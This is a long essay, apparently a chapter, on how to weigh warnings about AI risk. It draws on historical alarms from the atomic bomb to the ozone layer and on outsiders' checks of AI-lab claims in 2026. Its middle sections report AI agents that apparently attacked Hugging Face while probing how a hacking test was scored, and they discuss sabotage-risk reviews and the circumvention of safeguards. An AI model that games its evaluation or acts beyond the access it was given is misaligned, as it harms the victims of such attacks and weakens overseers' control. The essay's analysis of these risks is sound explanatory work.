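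Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Her main argument is that they make people accountable, because others can see who is repeatedly right about AI. This is a good reason to ask insiders for probabilities of events in the next few years, but not for probabilities of extinction, which nobody will ever be able to score.

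Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute has a better argument for the long-range figures. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Repeated surveys show how opinion changes over time. If the same experts raised their estimates from 3% to 15% after some event, outsiders would learn that the event had alarmed people who understood it, even if neither number was accurate.

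Stating a number can also make a decision worse. Khan's remark shows that one person can take 15% as comfort and another as a call for emergency measures. Some people multiply the probability by the value of every life that might ever exist. This produces a loss so large that a one-in-a-billion risk warrants as much effort as a one-in-ten risk, so the estimate has no influence on the decision. Harford adds the case of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

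The forecasters have shown that a government can't avoid making some judgement about the risk, but not that it should trust anyone's estimate of 10%. Putting a number on the risk is useful when it exposes an inconsistency, such as an official calling the danger serious but being unwilling to spend anything to reduce it. The number doesn't provide any evidence for the belief it expresses.

### Ranges instead of single figures

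A single probability doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the theory behind the warnings is wrong, in which case the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is right, in which case the risk is 50%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, even though she thinks the risk is most likely 0.1%. Someone who had measured the risk from a well-understood danger at 5% would report the same number, but the first forecaster could learn much more by testing the theory.

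Bates makes this point about long arguments with uncertain steps in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best single estimate of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was about 1.6%, but he thought a spread of possible risks was a more honest answer because "means are misleading". Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules reward the mean, when the median may be closer to what people intend by their belief. The mean is the right figure for a bet, though. The forecaster in the example should pay up to 5p for a ticket worth £1 if the disaster happens, assuming she could collect, even though the median of her two risks is only 0.1%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention is in much the same position, so it should use her mean but also know how she reached it.

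Some philosophers go further and say that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability. On this view, known as imprecise probability, she holds every value in a range, such as 1% to 20%, and new evidence changes each of them. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the bottom of her range from 1% to about 2% and the top from 20% to about 33%, so the danger would look more likely but her range would be wider.

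A range can be too wide to be useful. Someone who starts with everything from 0% to 100% will still have that range after any amount of ordinary evidence, because evidence multiplies the odds and this doesn't move either end. To learn anything, she must exclude some values at the start, which takes the same kind of judgement that critics distrust in a single figure. Still, the claim that the risk is between 1% and 20% is easier to defend than the claim that it is 10%, because it is weaker. Hubinger gave only a lower bound when he said "above 10%", and his listeners could have asked him for an upper one.

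Ranges also show which decisions depend on the disputed part of the estimate. Suppose estimates of the risk of extinction run from 1% to 20%. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.5%, everyone with an estimate in that range should support it, even if they disagree about the exact risk. If the safeguard is so expensive that it is worthwhile only above 5%, the decision depends on where in the range the risk lies. Giving only the midpoint, about 10%, would make the decision seem settled.

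## What earlier warnings show

Readers who trust nobody's estimate of the risk can still check how earlier warnings turned out. Over the past century, people have expected technology to destroy civilisation through deadlier weapons, nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, but civilisation has survived. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Landau-Taylor (2026) concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

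He also argues that if such fears were a response to technology, they should have appeared when machines first changed ordinary life. But he finds no popular fear of this kind at the start of the Industrial Revolution in the 1770s, or after the 1860s, when trains and electric light reached city dwellers. A few intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.

After the First World War, nearly every commentator in the West suddenly began to worry that the next war would end civilisation. By Landau-Taylor's reckoning, the war killed about the same share of people as the Napoleonic Wars, but it also destroyed a widespread belief that humanity had outgrown such wars. The feared technology has changed since then, but people still expect disaster. A sceptic can infer that people would dread AI whatever it could do, so their dread is almost no evidence of danger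 (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. He also credits some interwar writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though they exaggerated its effect on the course of a war. His essay concerns popular fears, which mostly grew out of public events. Insiders' warnings about AI are more like earlier cases where the evidence was still secret when someone raised the alarm.

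### Two secrets of the atomic bomb

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned the British government that a "super-bomb" was possible. They expected it to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, 1940).

Earlier discussions had seemed to rule out a uranium bomb because natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without sustaining an explosive chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up the other 0.7%. When one of its nuclei splits, it releases neutrons that can split others, and in a large enough lump this happens faster than the neutrons escape. They calculated that a lump of about 600 grams would be large enough.

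The memorandum was secret, but its argument used published physics, so any competent physicist who saw it could repeat the calculation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the government's adviser Henry Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a committee. Frisch and Peierls could not join it because they were refugees, but Thomson made them consultants. In 1941 the committee raised the estimate of the uranium needed to about 11 kilograms and still concluded that the bomb would work.

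The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, so the first estimate was about 80 times too low. The warning was still sound, because an aircraft could carry the larger amount too. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Frisch and Peierls also feared that Germany was already working on such a weapon, though they had no evidence of it. Germany had a uranium project, but it never came close to building a bomb.

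Two years later, Edward Teller, one of the physicists working for the American government, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy, the reaction might spread around the world and kill everyone. The public did not know about the question. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the atmosphere could not ignite, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945.

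Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602, which the government later declassified. They compared the energy that heated air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, mainly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they chose assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance that fast nuclei would react every time they met.

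Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. To sustain a reaction at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it exploded and all its energy went into the air, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

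A physicist with security clearance could check each step of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" in 1946, and anyone can do so now. The report said that its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. It was finished a year after the first atomic test, so the decision to go ahead with the test rested on earlier and less complete calculations.

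The public later heard a different account, in which the chance of a nuclear weapon setting the planet on fire was slightly less than three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this widely repeated figure to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck. When a letter-writer named Dudley cited it more than a decade afterwards, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

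Bethe was describing the result of the physics, but anyone who relies on a calculation must also allow for errors in it. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The atmospheric calculation was better protected against that kind of error, because Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed the worst about the reaction they understood least.

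### Weapons nobody could see

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, describes how little evidence there was for this "missile gap". American analysts knew of a few test flights and made rough guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these guesses by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun.

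In a secret 1960 estimate, the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have 35 missiles by mid-1960 and about 200 by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected only a few at first and about 50 by mid-1961, and the CIA's figures fell in between. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat because it wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. Its forecast was the furthest off, but even the Army and Navy guessed too high.

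To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that there were no missiles at any of the possible launch sites across an enormous closed country. In April 1960 a small working group led by an Army intelligence officer concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. This was close to the truth, but it contradicted the official estimate and did not settle the argument.

In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of the Corona satellite programme photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Bird and Bird write that the real missile gap had probably favoured the United States since 1959.

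The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it, a verdict that suited the agency. The forecasters do deserve credit for giving numbers and dates, because photographs could then rule out the figure of 200 missiles.

In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts known as Team B study the agency's secret files and look for a more threatening account of Soviet aims. In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a sombre view of the Soviet threat.

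One chapter concerned American missile submarines, which are safe only while nobody can find them. The official estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of being able to track these submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to detect submarines other than by sound, such as by their wakes or magnetic effects. Given that spending, it found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

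The spending was evidence that the Soviets wanted such a system and might eventually succeed, but the failure to find one could not be evidence that they had it. If no system existed, the Americans were certain to find nothing. If one did exist, they might have missed it, say, 80% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower a 30% estimate that the system existed to about 26%. Treating that failure as evidence for the system can lead to a belief that no finding could disprove. Team B did, however, ask for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer, and claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

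The outcome was less clear than that of the missile gap. According to International Business Times' *Russian Submarine*, declassified files show that the Soviets had a device for detecting wakes and that one of their submarines reportedly followed an American one for six days. Team B was therefore right that the West had underrated these methods. But trailing one submarine is much easier than finding a whole fleet at once, and no public evidence shows that the Soviets could do the latter. Team B also expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the historian Anne Cahn later gave the number as 235.

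The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the choice of members had determined the panel's conclusions in advance, but did not assess who was right about the Soviets. Two senators objected. Daniel Moynihan thought that an inquiry into why earlier estimates had been too mild naturally needed people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop wrote that nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Biased selection is a good reason to distrust a panel's agreement, but Wallop was right that it does not refute the panel's claims.

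The most harmful of these mistakes was about Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They released a shorter public version that left out many of the doubts. Its readers could not tell, for example, that much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. American officials circulated about a hundred reports based on his claims, which he later admitted inventing.

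People with access could have checked more than they did. The CIA took aluminium tubes bought by Iraq for parts of a uranium-enrichment plant, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were better suited to ordinary rockets. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out around 700 inspections without finding the suspected stockpiles. Supporters of the war took this as a sign of how well Iraq hid things, and they had some reason to, since Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s.

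The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

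### A language model held back

OpenAI gave an early AI warning of this kind in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It published a much smaller version and said it was not sure it had made the right decision. Headline writers turned this into a claim that the company had built something too dangerous to release, and critics accused it of seeking publicity.

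Outsiders could not examine the full model, but OpenAI had described how it worked, so others could try to build one. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released a copy of similar size that they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, then the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

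The lack of visible harm after August is some evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, because by then people could get such a model despite OpenAI's caution. It does not show that the concern about machine-written spam and impersonation was foolish, since later models made both much easier. OpenAI correctly identified a type of harm but probably overestimated how much of it GPT-2 would cause. It warned only that misuse was possible and did not say how much to expect or when, so nobody can say exactly how wrong it was.

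### Two warnings made in public

Warnings based on public information have also been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich used published figures to predict that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. His reasoning was simply that population was growing faster than food supplies. Famines killed a few million people that decade, but fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than he had thought possible. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

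In 1980 Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, after allowing for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He did not conclude that his theory was wrong, and in 2009 he and his wife, Anne, wrote that the most serious flaw in his book *The Population Bomb* might have been its optimism about the future.

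In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals released by spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so Molina and Rowland reasoned that the chemicals would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other chemists could test every reaction in a laboratory and look for the products in the air.

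Early predictions of how much ozone CFCs would destroy were much less reliable than the explanation of how they would destroy it. American scientific panels put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third or more, which no model had predicted. Researchers found that ice clouds in the polar stratosphere sped up the reactions, and in 1987 aircraft measured high levels of reactive chlorine where the ozone was disappearing. That year governments agreed to limit CFCs, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover.

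### What separated the sound warnings

| Case | Stated mechanism | Calculation others could repeat | Date or number to check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | yes | yes | amount of uranium | sound, though the amount was far too low |
| Burning atmosphere, 1942–46 | yes | yes | energy gained and lost | calculation removed the fear |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | partly | no, mostly guesses about factories | missiles per year | false |
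| Team B on submarines, 1976 | partly | no | none | largely unsupported |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | partly | no | sites to inspect | false |
| GPT-2, 2019 | yes | no, but others could copy the model | none | little visible harm |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | yes | only a crude one | deaths by decade | false |
| Ozone, 1974 | yes | yes | percentage of ozone lost | sound, though the numbers kept changing |

The best guide in these cases is a calculation that other people could repeat. Both well-founded warnings had one, and physicists also used one to rule out a burning atmosphere. A mechanism alone is a poor guide, since Ehrlich had one and was wrong. Dates do not make a warning true either, as Ehrlich and the Air Force both show, but they let people reject a false one sooner.

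How people responded to corrections also mattered. Thomson's committee changed Frisch and Peierls's figure but kept their conclusion because it still held. Ozone researchers revised their forecasts repeatedly. Inspectors were in Iraq for almost four months, but officials gave their findings little weight.

Eight cases can suggest such a pattern but cannot prove it. They were easy to find because they were famous, and knowing how they ended makes it tempting to see good method in the successes and bad method in the failures. Castle Bravo's designers had a mechanism, calculations and expert review, and still got the yield wrong by a factor of 2.5. A proper test would take every serious warning from some period, have judges score each one's method without knowing the outcome, and compare the scores with what happened.

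The warnings about AI meet these criteria only in part. Christiano and others have described a mechanism, and some of its early steps lead to testable predictions. But nobody has a calculation comparable to LA-602 for the loss of human control, or one showing that such a loss cannot happen.

### Which cases to count

The argument from failed prophecies depends on which past warnings are counted. Landau-Taylor gives about five examples apart from AI. If each danger had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, close to the lower limit Evan Hubinger gave for AI, the chance that none of the five would do so was 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even someone who took each danger seriously should therefore have expected civilisation to survive all five. Nuclear war and global warming could also still end civilisation, so it is too early to count those warnings as failed.

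A larger class gives a different answer. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating how likely something is when little else is known:

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

With no apocalypses in five cases, the estimate is 1 in 7, or about 14%. A sceptic could lower it to 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, by adding 195 failed religious prophecies, but would need to explain why those prophecies are evidence about AI. Somebody worried about AI could get a much higher figure by choosing a handful of warnings in which scientists set out a physical mechanism, as they did for ozone loss. She would need to explain why AI belongs in that group when no one can yet set out a comparable mechanism for it.

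There is no neutral way to choose which earlier warnings to compare with a new one, but the comparison is more useful if they resemble the new one in whatever made them right or wrong. The record of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk and ask for evidence. It cannot replace examining that evidence, because the next warning may differ from the failed ones in whatever made them wrong.

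### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can also turn out wrong because people acted on the warning. If a town evacuates before a flood and nobody drowns, the warning worked, even though the deaths it predicted didn't happen. Someone who counts it as a false alarm will trust the next warning too little.

The usual example of an earlier warning is the year 2000 computer fault. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked like 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Engineers such as the British software expert Martyn Thomas say the repairs prevented serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks much of the money was wasted. He points out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

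Both sides would have expected calm in well-prepared countries, so it cannot settle the dispute. Evidence from places that did less to prepare is more informative and favours Quiggin, though many of them used fewer computers or ran software that its makers had already repaired for richer customers, and a small business could fix a fault after it appeared. Some repairs were clearly necessary, though that does not justify the whole bill. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward watched programs fail, and in the 1990s a Michigan greengrocer's tills kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

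When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is easy to claim that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs its own evidence. There is plenty of evidence for ozone. Scientists measured the loss before governments acted, and then measured chlorine falling and ozone starting to return. Ehrlich's famine warning is harder to defend this way. His defenders can say that fear of famine encouraged crop research, but plant breeders had begun developing the new wheat in the 1940s, and he had written that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths.

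### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Nobody could record human extinction, a problem philosophers call an observer selection effect. It does not excuse most of the failures on Landau-Taylor's list, because mass starvation, a poisoned environment or a devastating war would have left many survivors to write about it. The effect matters for dangers that would kill everyone, or nearly everyone.

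For natural dangers, humanity's long survival still provides a useful limit. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is r, the chance of surviving that long is

(1 − r)^200,000

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concluded that the risk of humanity dying out from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is roughly 0.1% a century. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%. The limit covers asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and any natural danger nobody has thought of.

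They also checked whether observer selection could have misled them, by modelling several ways in which survival might be necessary for anyone to ask the question. They found that only rather implausible ones would change the result much. Their limit also agrees with how long other mammal species and extinct relatives of humans lasted. People can observe those extinctions, so the comparison largely avoids observer selection.

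The three researchers point out that none of this applies to new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same calculation, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving until now even if the risk of extinction from them had been as high as 1 in 35 each year. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the record puts no limit on its risk.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that even natural records can make large disasters look rarer than they are. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of striking during some period, and would have prevented humans from existing in 90% of cases. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 escape the disaster and another 50 suffer it but still produce people. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate it by a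 factor of 5.5, and the error would be larger for a disaster more likely to prevent humans from existing.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose the disaster's true chance is either 50% or 5%, and people find no sign of it in their past. If they take their existence for granted, they compare the share of inhabited planets that would have no sign of it in each case. That share is about 91% if the chance is 50% and 99.5% if it is 5%, so finding no sign favours the lower risk by only 1.1 to 1. If they count their existence too, they compare the share of all planets that escape the disaster, which is 50% or 95%. The evidence then favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1, and there is no anthropic shadow to correct for.

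The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports counting humanity's survival as evidence. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, yet he has every reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas no one existed beforehand to see whether humans would appear. Geologists can avoid some of the dispute by counting craters on the Moon, where impacts kill no observers. AI has no such substitute, because the risk can't be estimated from a period before the danger existed.

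## How private evidence can be checked from outside

The best way to judge past warnings was by a calculation that other people could repeat. Hardly anyone outside a frontier laboratory can repeat its tests, because only its staff can run the unreleased models. Outsiders therefore have to rely on people the company has given access, whose findings are more credible if they can publish conclusions the company dislikes. In 2026 outsiders checked three important claims in this way, with mixed success.

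### A model too good at hacking to release

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems first. Sceptics suspected hype, as they had when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

As part of its evidence, Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports of security flaws. According to a summary by the software vendor WaveSpeed, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. But they worked for Anthropic, so their review was closer to quality control than to an outside check. Outsiders could examine some of the flaws once they were repaired, including one that had survived in an operating system for 27 years. The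 unrepaired flaws stayed private because publishing them would have helped criminals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. If the model's true success rate were 1 in 100, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would have been about 1 in 9,000. The April result is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic did not make up the ability. The rise from three to six is much weaker evidence of improvement. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, the later one would be ahead by three or more nearly one time in five.

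The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so the tests could not show outsiders how the model would do against a bank with a good security team. A hacking test also could not show whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model, because that depends on how soon rivals would release something similar and how quickly software companies would fix their products.

### OpenAI's account of the July attack

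Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. Four days later OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it while the company was testing their hacking ability. Outsiders had reason to doubt OpenAI's account, because the company might play down its negligence or present an engineering blunder as proof of its models' frightening power. Melanie Mitchell's complaint was close to the second of these.

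On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own. METR's *Featured Research* lists its investigation as a partnership and adds that METR accepts no payment for such work. The reports confirmed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 took part. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, which had been the obvious explanation.

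The best evidence that the attack happened came from its victim, Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have invented the attack. METR's conclusion about the agents' purpose is less certain, because investigators had to infer it from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. An investigation of one incident also cannot show how often such attacks would happen with the usual safeguards in place.

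### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The third claim was the hardest to check because it concerned the cause of a trend inside a company. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Later that month, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that AI had made progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

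People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are now very old, so the trial is no guide to how much current models help, but it is a good reason to distrust impressions. Even people who fear AI had doubts about Anthropic's figures. In April Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speedup in the staff's work very unlikely, and estimated that it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

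METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced long extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of who had contributed what, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before.

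| Estimate | Evidence | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5, September | the company's own assessment | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | test scores, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| METR, November | test scores, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | all the evidence it saw | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

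METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its computing power faster. Its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives as about 80%, was much rougher. On the simplest reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold speed-up, and without it Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this came from informal polls, to which METR gave hardly any weight.

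Outsiders could have found part of this from public data. In April Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, reported that progress was speeding up on three of four public measures. It thought the cause was probably the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But public data could not show whether the change came from a new technique or from work done by AI itself.

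METR's result is more credible because it surprised its own team. According to thezvi, they had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Reviewers are less likely to have read ambiguous evidence generously when the result contradicts what they expected. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR about the result.

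METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers of that version could not have discovered.

Anthropic had the right to black out any non-public information in a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admitted that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals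 how to go faster. By the disclosure argument, outsiders could reasonably have assumed the worst if the company had kept quiet. Here, someone with no shares in Anthropic had seen the hidden evidence and could report what conclusion it supported.

METR listed ways it might be wrong. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look impressive. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more detailed data arrived.

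Five days later Anthropic added a statement of its own to the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company now considered this threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. American investors can sue over serious falsehoods in a prospectus, so companies have good reason not to invent things there. But investors can also sue over omitted dangers, which encourages lawyers to include every risk they can think of.

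### Saying beforehand what would change the conclusion

A company that tests its own model chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result. Reporting standards let outsiders see those choices. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to draw up a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

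Under the STREAM checklist, a company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It should also give the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and how people scored on the same questions. A model may refuse dangerous requests while its safeguards are on but answer them after someone finds a way around those safeguards, so a low score means little unless readers know which case the company tested. The company should also state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered this before testing.

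Registering a test in advance matters because a company with several results can otherwise report only the one it likes. Suppose a harmless model would look safe on a given test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. A reader who thinks the model is 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to 25% if the company registers a single test and the model looks safe. But if the company runs five independent tests and reports only the most reassuring result, a dangerous model will look safe on at least one of them 83% of the time, so the reader's estimate should fall only to about 45%. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to frighten people and reports only its most alarming result.

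A company that can't publish a document yet can still prove later that it had the document. It puts the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string immediately. Nobody can work out the text from the string, or find a different text that gives the same string. When it is safe, the company publishes the document, and anybody can check that the two match. Anthropic did this in April for some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The method proves that the document existed when the string was published, but not that its contents are true. A forecaster could also publish strings for ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the successful one, so readers need to know how many strings the forecaster published.

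*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes similar rules for research papers, with eight principles, including independent verification, and four levels of disclosure for findings that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. The rules are meant to make safety claims easier to inspect and challenge, not to certify that any system is safe. In a pilot with ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie classified all ten papers without an independent check, but a larger study with a second reader is under way.

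Neither proposal can make up for a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues write that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could meet every reporting requirement with a test that was far too easy to reveal anything.

### Letting outsiders in

An outside reviewer can ask for information that a company did not think to report or preferred to leave out. METR has done this under several agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether a model might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic showed it the whole document, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discussed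 what the public version left out. The second arrangement is particularly useful because readers can learn whether the missing passages would have changed their view of the risk.

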